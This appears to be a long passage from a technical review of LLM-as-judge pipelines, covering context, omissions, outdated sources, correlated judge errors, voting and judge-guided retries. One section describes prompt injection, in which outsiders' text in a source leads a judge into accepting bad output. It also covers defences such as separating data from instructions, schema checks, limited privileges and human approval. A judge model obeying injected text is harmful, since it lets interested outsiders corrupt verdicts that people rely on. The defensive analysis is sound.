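In a test on 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target the team had set in advance. When they gave the judge everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

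Two changes to the prompt reduced false alarms. Telling the judge which requirements the answer had to meet removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer but did not help it find more errors. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a point. Code can also at least confirm that each cited sentence exists. By contrast, when the judge had to restate the source before judging long summaries, its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665.

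Most of these experiments on form are single runs with one judge and one dataset. Kumar and colleagues also tested a theory from cybernetics about what any regulator must know about the system it controls. They made 83 testable predictions and tested 81. Fifty were right about the direction of the effect, but only 32 met the standard set for them, and most of the quantitative predictions failed. The large difference between judges with and without the source held up well, but the exact sizes of the other effects may differ on another task.

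### Facts that the output leaves out

A judge that checks each extracted fact against the source cannot find facts that the generator never extracted. Suppose a paper on PET recycling reports eight experiments and the generator produces records for seven. The judge compares each record with the paper and accepts all seven. The residual defect rate is zero even though one experiment is missing, because error rates count only outputs that the generator produced. The judge had the whole paper but was prompted only to check the seven records. Showing it only the sentences nearest to the output's claims makes omissions even harder to catch, since the evidence of an omission is usually elsewhere in the paper.

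*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tests whether judges can find omissions when they do have to look for them. The judges compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation it describes. The study cites published audits of AI-written notes in which omissions accounted for 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy is missing a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in the other 202 a fact has been added or altered. They tried eight versions of an ordinary judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged each note once or eight times.

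When a note contained added or altered facts, the judges rated it below its clean copy in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with omissions, the figure was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. A deployed judge has no clean copy to compare against, so its flag rate on single notes matters more. The two judge versions that flagged the most notes with omissions (40% and 42%) also flagged about 32% of the clean ones. The version that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean notes. On a separate set of medical texts with errors labelled by physicians, the same version caught 51.3% of wrong statements at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

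The judge can compare a wrong statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare. Asking the judge more firmly to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. Repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation did not produce a usable detector. Giving a simple judge more room to reason helped somewhat, raising its paired score from 0.570 to 0.670 on a held-out part of the benchmark.

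Reversing the check worked better. One model call lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second call removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity, and the judge then checks whether the note contains each fact. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is absent. This method produced the 24.6% detection rate and 2.7% false-alarm rate on constructed notes given earlier. It caught 39.7% of the omissions that the benchmark graded as critical.

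A cheaper method puts the same procedure into a single prompt and gives the model a large reasoning budget. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It costs about $0.05 a note, compared with $0.45 for the full pipeline, but it returns only a score, so a reviewer has to search for the missing fact. The full pipeline identifies that fact.

Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more than giving the judge the list of facts. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired result only from 0.570 to 0.634, while asking for separate present-or-absent verdicts raised it to 0.786. Averaging these verdicts into a coverage score loses much of the gain, because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the average. On the held-out notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.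 The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6%.

Both methods fail when a fact missing from one section appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a doctor's finding may be missing from the examination section but still mentioned in the assessment. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. A reader who looks only where the finding belongs will miss it, though such a note is arguably not deficient.

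The pipeline is also worse than the ordinary judges at spotting added or altered facts (0.66 on pairs), since a fabricated statement doesn't remove any true fact. A system that needs to catch both kinds of error therefore needs two checks, one that looks for each output statement in the source and one that looks for each source fact in the output. For the PET records, the second check would list the experiments in each paper and look for a record of each.

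The benchmark may favour these methods, because its builders also started by listing the facts in each transcript. As a partial check, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But that physician co-wrote the study, and no independent clinician has checked the judges' verdicts.

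Among real notes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which a review panel had found nothing wrong. With a threshold reset for real notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

### Sources that are out of date

An output can also agree with its source and still be wrong because a newer document has replaced that source. Pipelines that work with contracts, regulations or technical standards often record which document replaced which, and the judge may receive the relevant entry.

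*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when this record has gaps. It used 48 cases in which one RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard, had replaced another. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited the old one. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence mentioning the replacement. An error counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

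When shown a correct entry from the record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about as many as a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old documents as still in force. The table gives the number of errors caught among the 24 affected cases.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as unverified note | Record with warning of gaps |
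|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even when the entry contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. The judges made no comment on most of the errors they missed. A second random choice of deletions gave similar results, though half of its cases were the same as in the first.

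It is not clear whether the judges overlooked the conflict or noticed it and trusted the record. When Shah and colleagues added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other judges used it in three or fewer. A developer can easily get some evidence on this by adding such an option and counting how often the judge uses it.

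When warned that the record was incomplete, three judges again caught most of the defects that the record had led them to miss, but they also raised false alarms again. The test included 48 correct answers that cited a document a newer one had updated but not replaced. Given only the texts, the judges each wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of these answers. Given the record as well, Claude flagged 4 and the other three flagged none. With the warning added, GPT-5.5 flagged 8, Claude 7 and Gemini 6. The warning seems to have made these three judges ignore the whole record, including the parts that were right.

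It may be better to do the lookup in ordinary code and have the judge assess the texts without the record. A person could then review any case where the lookup and the judge disagree. Shah and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would send some correct answers to review.

The judges' results from the texts alone may also overstate how well they catch outdated citations, because most of the replacement RFCs had nearly the same title as the old ones. Where the titles differed, the number caught ranged from 13 of 15 for GPT-5.5 to 2 of 15 for Gemma, and an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original. An evaluation should also include answers that were correct on the date in question. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, a smaller model, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents when they were still in force.

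### Text written by outsiders

A judge needs the source to evaluate an output, but outsiders often write the source, which may be a web page, an uploaded file or an email. The output may also quote from it. Such text can contain wording that the judge treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

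Databases once had a similar weakness, and developers solved it by passing data separately, so that the database engine can never run it as a command. A language model has no equivalent mechanism because it processes its whole prompt as one sequence of text. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix. One of the article's examples is a system that scores job applications, which is a judge whose input comes from people with a direct interest in the verdict.

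For a runtime filter, the danger is a false accept that someone causes deliberately. A false accept rate measured on ordinary outputs is a poor measure of this risk because it reflects the judge's accidental mistakes. An outsider who finds wording that gets a bad output accepted can also reuse it.

The first defence is to separate data from instructions as far as possible. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* recommends structuring prompts so that documents and user text are clearly material to analyse. In a judge's prompt, only the developer would write the criteria, and labelled boundaries would enclose the source and the output. David C says such marking makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because they can be reworded endlessly. Sending only the relevant sentences puts less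 outside text in the prompt, but those sentences could include the harmful part.

A fixed output format limits what a manipulated judge can return. The format might allow only "accept" or "reject", a reason from a closed list and the identifiers of the chunks the judge relied on. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* recommends checking a model's output against the expected format, for example with a predefined schema, before acting on it. SC Media reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, also encourages such automatic checks. But format checks can't catch a manipulated judge that returns "accept", because that is a valid output.

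Ordinary code should therefore also test the content wherever it can do so without a language model. For a PET record, a program can confirm that the cited chunks exist and contain the stated temperature, recalculate a mass from the ratio and the quantities in the methods section, and reject a yield above 100%. Text in the paper cannot make such a program skip a test, although a false number will still pass if it is consistent with the rest of the paper. David C likewise puts more weight on such safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

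Limited permissions reduce the damage when these defences fail. A judge that only returns a verdict does not need to browse the web, send messages or write to the database, and a small program can act on the verdict. David C relays the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If this rule is applied strictly to a runtime filter, an "accept" based on an outsider's document should not by itself trigger anything the outsider would not be allowed to do. Adding a record to a draft dataset may be fine, but approving a payment would need a further check. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for high-risk actions such as sending external emails or changing access rights.

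Official advice on AI agents, which plan and act by themselves, is similar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models they are built on, including prompt injection. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and four other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-published the guidance (CISA, 2026). When it announced the guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) called for strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight, and advised organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. A judge that only returns a verdict is less exposed than an agent with tools, but the difference shrinks if its verdict automatically triggers other actions.

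David C also recommends logging enough to detect suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine their wording. In a filter, these attempts may appear as a run of rejected or malformed outputs from the same source. Some risk will remain even with all these measures, and David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate it.

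## Errors shared by generator and judge, and when more judges help

A judge's approval is good evidence only if the judge would probably have rejected a wrong output, so it adds little when the judge and the generator tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge answers four-option multiple-choice questions with 80% accuracy and accepts any output that matches its own answer. If its mistakes were unrelated to the generator's, it would accept about 7% of wrong answers, because it would have to be wrong itself (20%) and pick the same wrong option (one in three). If it instead erred on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and picked the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it would accept 30% of wrong answers.

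*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model's answers served as the key for grading others, it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate ones because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions where its own answer was wrong.

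### When one model does both jobs

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. They measured how much filtering could reduce the defect rate, which is the base defect rate minus the residual defect rate and equals the gain in accuracy. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest across families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Even across families, judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's.

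Part of the reason may be that some models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of solutions from older model families. A second look by the same model then mostly repeats a check that already missed the mistake.

A lenient judge would accept many of its own errors even if it were no more likely to accept them than other models' errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated leniency from this self-bias using questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for judges' leniency and how hard the errors were to spot, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was the judge's own. A judge that accepted half of comparable errors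 from other models would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Even when the model solved the question again without seeing the original answer, 79% of its new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it.

### Favouritism and shared mistakes

Early work described the problem as favouritism. According to *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models prefer their own text even when other models' outputs are better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%. Across nine judges, similarity to the judge predicted higher scores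 even after controlling for accuracy. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Studies disagree about how common favouritism is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to always prefer its own answers to a weak rival's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that still found a preference for the judge's own model family after adjusting for quality, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of three families. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), the bias is clearest when models score or compare free-form text.

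For a runtime filter, shared mistakes matter more than favouritism. Hiding who wrote an output may reduce favouritism, but the judges in Jin and colleagues' test didn't know the author and still passed their own errors more often.

### Two judges that must both accept

A common response is to add a second judge and deliver an output only if both accept it. If the judges' false accept rates are *f*₁ and *f*₂ and their errors are independent, the combined rate is *f*₁*f*₂. If their verdicts on defective outputs have correlation ρ, it is:

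combined false accept rate = *f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

If two judges each accept 30% of bad records, this is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. Replacing *f* with *t* in the same formula gives the combined true accept rate. The table applies the formula to the running example's 10,000 records, 1,000 of which are bad. Each judge accepts 95% of good records, and ρ is the same for good and bad records.

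| Correlation | Bad records accepted | Good records rejected | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge only | 300 | 450 | 3.4% |
| 0 | 90 | 878 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 132 | 792 | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 174 | 707 | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 216 | 621 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 450 | 3.4% |

When the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the pair accepts almost twice as many bad records as it would if their errors were independent. Once the first judge has accepted a bad record, the second accepts it 58% of the time, compared with 30% under independence.

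Correlation also reduces the number of good records lost. In every row with a correlation between 0 and 0.6, the second judge rejects about two more good records for each extra bad one it stops, compared with only 0.64 for the first judge. The ideal second judge would disagree with the first about bad records and agree with it about good ones, so measuring the two correlations separately is useful.

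### How much a panel adds

For a panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. It measures how much information the average of the votes carries, and does not directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

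Three studies estimated it on different tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked product attributes, such as colour or material, against catalogue text.

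| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: seven models, three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which raises the error rate. But even on items where at least 80% of 100 human annotators gave the same answer, the nine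 judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

In the product study, by contrast, the panel beat each of its members. An expert reviewed 100 of its unanimous verdicts and overturned none, compared with 12 of 300 split verdicts. Zero in 100 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The panel may have done better here because product descriptions often state the colour outright. For this kind of extraction, unanimity seems a reasonable sign that a record needs no further review. The 21 verdicts cost about $0.02 per product.

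Judges on a panel can also reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges with strict thresholds to train models to answer factual questions or admit ignorance. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The judges were especially doubtful about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers in this category. Such a panel can remove most of a category while its overall figures look normal, as with the unusual records described earlier.

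### When a majority vote lowers precision

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact condition under which repeated verdicts do harm. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the true and false accept rates of a single verdict, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ those of a majority of *k* verdicts on the same output. The majority lowers the attainable precision when:

*F*ₖ / *F*₁ > *T*ₖ / *T*₁

In other words, it does harm if it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. This follows from the earlier odds formula, in which the judge's contribution to the residual defect rate is *f*/*t*. Iyengar derives the condition for pipelines that can keep generating candidates, but the ratio matters in the same way when each item gets one attempt.

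Majority voting amplifies the more likely verdict on each answer, even when that verdict is wrong. If a wrong answer has a 75% chance of passing any one verdict, it will almost certainly pass a large vote. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are of this kind and the rest pass only 5% of the time, so a single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many verdicts accepts 60%. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the others never do, voting doesn't change the share of correct answers accepted. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, precision therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

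The vote can still help when false accepts rise, if true accepts rise faster. If each correct answer instead has a 60% chance of passing a single verdict, a majority vote over many verdicts accepts all of them, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight LLM judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table compares the majority vote of nine calls with a single call.

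| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| True accept rate | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Effect on attainable precision | lower on 61% of problems | higher on 86% of problems |
| Average attainable precision | 0.72, unchanged | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Change in final success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Using nine calls raised the false accept rate from 50.7% to 53.4% but cut false rejects from 6.9% to 4.5%, so the extra calls slightly increased yield without improving precision. On GPQA, the extra calls lowered both error rates, and the gain in final success grew with the number of candidate answers, from 1.2 points with four to 4.8 points with 64.

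Average error rates predicted that gain poorly because they don't reflect how the judges' errors varied with difficulty. Using one pair of rates for all GPQA questions gave a forecast of 3.7 to 10.0 points, while a forecast based on the judges' verdicts on individual questions was within 0.2 points of the actual gain. A small labelled sample with several verdicts per output can show whether a vote is worthwhile before a team pays for nine calls on every output.

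### Majority, veto and unanimity

The number of votes needed to pass can matter more than the number of judges. With three independent judges at the running example's rates, a majority rule accepts 21.6% of bad records and 99.3% of good ones, both better than a single judge. Requiring unanimity lowers the share of bad records accepted to 2.7%, but it also lowers the share of good records accepted to 85.7%, so one good record in seven is rejected. If the judges' errors are correlated, both rules perform more like a single judge.

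If each judge accepts most bad outputs, a majority vote catches even fewer of them than a single judge does. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on school students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four rejections could block an output, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. Jain and colleagues used labelled data to choose the threshold of four, so another task would need its own labels.

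The strictest single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback. In this dataset, about 75 of every 1,000 outputs were invalid. The four-vote veto would stop 23 of them and reject 42 valid ones, while Gemini alone would stop 40 and reject 150.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026, *Vibe Coding on Trial*) tested every possible jury drawn from six open models, where a jury accepted a database query only if all its members did. They ran all 492 queries to check which were correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all correct queries but also more than 60% of wrong ones. The best pairs and trios still accepted nearly all correct queries and brought the share of wrong ones accepted below about 60%. Juries of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

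Results varied a lot between juries of the same size, and juries with weaker models tended to do worse. CodeLlama was no better than chance at judging its own queries. The strongest models appeared to judge their own work well, but they made few mistakes, so their false accept rates are based on a handful of queries.

### Changing the model, the evidence or the check

Using a judge from another family is the simplest change, and Lu and colleagues' results support it when the generator would otherwise judge its own output. Mixing families in a panel helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. In the product study, three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

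Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models made errors more independent. The average error correlation was 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, against about 0.4 among the leading models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The small models were right only 66% of the time, so requiring all of them to approve an output would block many good ones. Kim and colleagues' grading results suggest that a judge weaker than the generator will reject correct answers to questions the judge would have got wrong.

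Giving a judge different evidence can reduce both kinds of error, as the source document did in tests by Kumar and colleagues. A second judge with the same incomplete prompt cannot supply that evidence, whatever model family it comes from.

A different type of judge may still repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. On 92 medical items that one decision model misjudged, three LLM judges repeated its error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent.

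Jin and colleagues had more success when they changed the question. They had the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then identified the smallest visible difference between the two answers. In a fresh call, the model checked the image for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule converted its observation into a verdict. For a PET record with a disputed catalyst mass, the equivalent would be to ask the model only what quantity the methods section gives and have a program calculate the mass.

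This check caught 23.9% of false accepts but also overturned 12.1% of true accepts. Because Jin and colleagues' models made many errors, the check corrected more wrong verdicts (2,809) than it overturned right ones (1,064). At the same rates, it would remove 72 bad records and about 1,035 good ones from the running example's 8,850 accepted records, or about 14 good records for each bad one. From the 560 accepted records from unusual sources, it would remove 48 bad and 44 good. If the rates carried over to text, the check would make sense for that group, preferably with a person reviewing the rejects, but not for the whole dataset.

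## Retries and revisions guided by the judge

When the judge rejects an output, the pipeline can ask the generator for a new one, or pass on the judge's comments and ask for a revision. Over a longer period, developers can also rewrite the generator's prompt until more of its outputs pass. All three methods raise the number of outputs the judge accepts, but they give the generator different amounts of information about the judge. A new attempt uses none of the judge's comments, a revision responds to comments on one output, and a tuned prompt reflects hundreds of verdicts. As the generator is fitted more closely to the judge, acceptance may become weaker evidence that an output is correct.

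### Fresh attempts

Suppose the pipeline keeps asking for new outputs for one item until the judge accepts one. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. In the earlier notation, *a* is (1 − *d*)*t* and *s* is (1 − *d*)*t* + *df*, where *d* is now the chance of a defect on this particular item. For the first correct acceptance to come on attempt *r*, the judge must first reject *r* − 1 outputs, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*r* − 1), and then accept a correct one. Adding these probabilities over *N* attempts gives:

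chance of delivering a correct output within *N* tries = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the chance that an accepted output is correct. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one output within *N* tries, and it approaches one as *N* grows. More tries don't change the first factor, so the chance of success can't exceed *a*/*s*. Iyengar proves a general version of this formula for several generators. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same result for single steps in a chain of reasoning, and notes that it holds only while the checking rule stays the same.

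For a single item, an output accepted on the tenth try is no more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first. But across a dataset, the residual defect rate rises with retries because some items are harder than others.

In a hypothetical pipeline that processes 10,000 items, the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of defective ones. The generator is right 95% of the time on the 8,000 easy items and 20% of the time on the 2,000 hard ones.

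| Tries allowed | Yield | Correct outputs delivered | Defective outputs delivered | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 7,600 | 600 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 8,412 | 884 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 8,585 | 1,040 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 8,659 | 1,129 | 11.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 8,753 | 1,247 | 12.5% |

The judge rejects the first output for 660 easy items and 1,140 hard ones. Hard items make up a fifth of the dataset but 63% of the items that get a first retry and 92% of those that get a second. Among the outputs the judge finally accepts, 56% of those for hard items are wrong, compared with 1.6% of those for easy items.

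Three retries still raise the share of items with a correct output from 76% to 87%. The first retry adds 812 correct outputs and 284 defective ones. The third adds only 74 correct outputs and 89 defective ones, so it is worthwhile only if a correct output does more good than a defective one does harm.

A forecast from average rates would miss this. The generator in the example is right 80% of the time overall, and with that average, the formula predicts a residual defect rate of 7.3% for any number of tries. It also predicts that four tries will deliver correct outputs for 93% of items, but the true figure is 87%. Iyengar gives a real example of this mistake. Llama-3-8B solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them, but the actual figure is 61% because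 the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Switching to another generator for the retry helps less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### How many tries are worth having

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed early on that an imperfect check limits what retries can achieve. At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one if it tried often enough. Stroebl and colleagues had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the benchmark's own unit tests to choose which program to submit, and a much larger set of tests to determine whether it was correct.

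The share of submitted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, for the same reason as in the example above. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts went to the hard tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of their programs that passed the tests were wrong.

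Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, even with computation treated as free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. A penalty of 4 would rule out even the first retry in the example above, since the penalty for 284 defects would outweigh the value of 812 correct outputs.

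They assumed that the unit tests never reject a correct program, but LLM judges often reject good outputs, so a retry has more to recover. In the example, 400 of the 1,800 outputs that the judge rejects on the first try are correct. The best number of tries also depends on the judge's threshold, so a team should choose the two together.

Storing the attempt number with each accepted output is useful. In the example, 7.3% of the outputs accepted on the first try are defective, compared with 26% of those accepted on the first retry, 48% on the second and 54% on the third. Human review of only the 1,589 outputs accepted after a retry would cover 529 of the 1,129 defects.

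The pipeline also needs a rule for items that run out of tries. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (2026) describes a system that allows three corrections and then delivers the attempt with the highest confidence, marked low-confidence. Netflix also stops after three retries. Delivering a rejected output is risky because the items left at the end are nearly all hard. In the example, 98% of the outputs that the judge rejects for hard items are wrong, so people who ignore the low-confidence mark would be better off with an empty field.

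The formula assumes that each try produces a new output and a new, independent verdict. A generator may instead return the same wrong record every time. If the judge's verdict varies between calls and it accepts that record 30% of the time, the record has a 76% chance of getting through within four tries. A pipeline can prevent this increase by recognising identical outputs and reusing the first verdict.

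### Revising in response to comments

A revision can fix an error that a fresh attempt would repeat, but it can also introduce the judge's mistakes into the output. If the judge wrongly rejects a good output and the pipeline makes a fresh attempt, the new output may still be good. If the generator instead revises the output to address the judge's false complaint, it may change something that was right.

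Kumar and colleagues measured both effects. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the faults in each output, the model that wrote the output revised it, and a program or answer key scored the result. This scoring method mattered because a second LLM judge might have made the same errors as the first and counted the damage as improvement.

Their main test used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. The uninformed judge saw the response but not the instruction. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on factual questions, where the uninformed judge saw the question but not the source, and on arithmetic problems, where it saw the worked solution but not the problem. The table gives the results after one round of revision.

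| | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Comments from uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Comments from informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No comments, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Error report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction test, models revised worse with the uninformed judge's comments than with no comments. Models that were only told to revise could reread the instruction, and they fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. With the uninformed judge's comments, they fixed about as many (90) but broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else.

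Most deployed judges see more than this one did, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as happens when those are in the developer's system prompt. Across 300 responses, revisions based on its comments met 28 requirements that the originals had missed, but missed 66 that the originals had met. The share of requirements met fell by 8.0 percentage points, whereas telling the models to revise without comments raised it by 5.9.

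### Repeated rounds and false complaints

More rounds of comments from the original uninformed judge made the damage worse. On the same 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% in the first round, 70.6% in the second and 68.3% in the third. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2. Models that received no comments reached 89.9% after three rounds, more than the 87.4% reached with comments from an informed judge that Kumar and colleagues ran once per response instead of three times.

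They also repeated the one-round experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Uninformed comments again lowered all three scores, by 9.2 points on instructions, 7.3 on factual questions and 3.7 on arithmetic. Informed comments raised them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, far more than Gemini's had. Two further runs of each condition gave results in the same direction. The harm from uninformed comments therefore looks fairly robust across these two judges, but the benefit of informed comments depends a lot on the judge.

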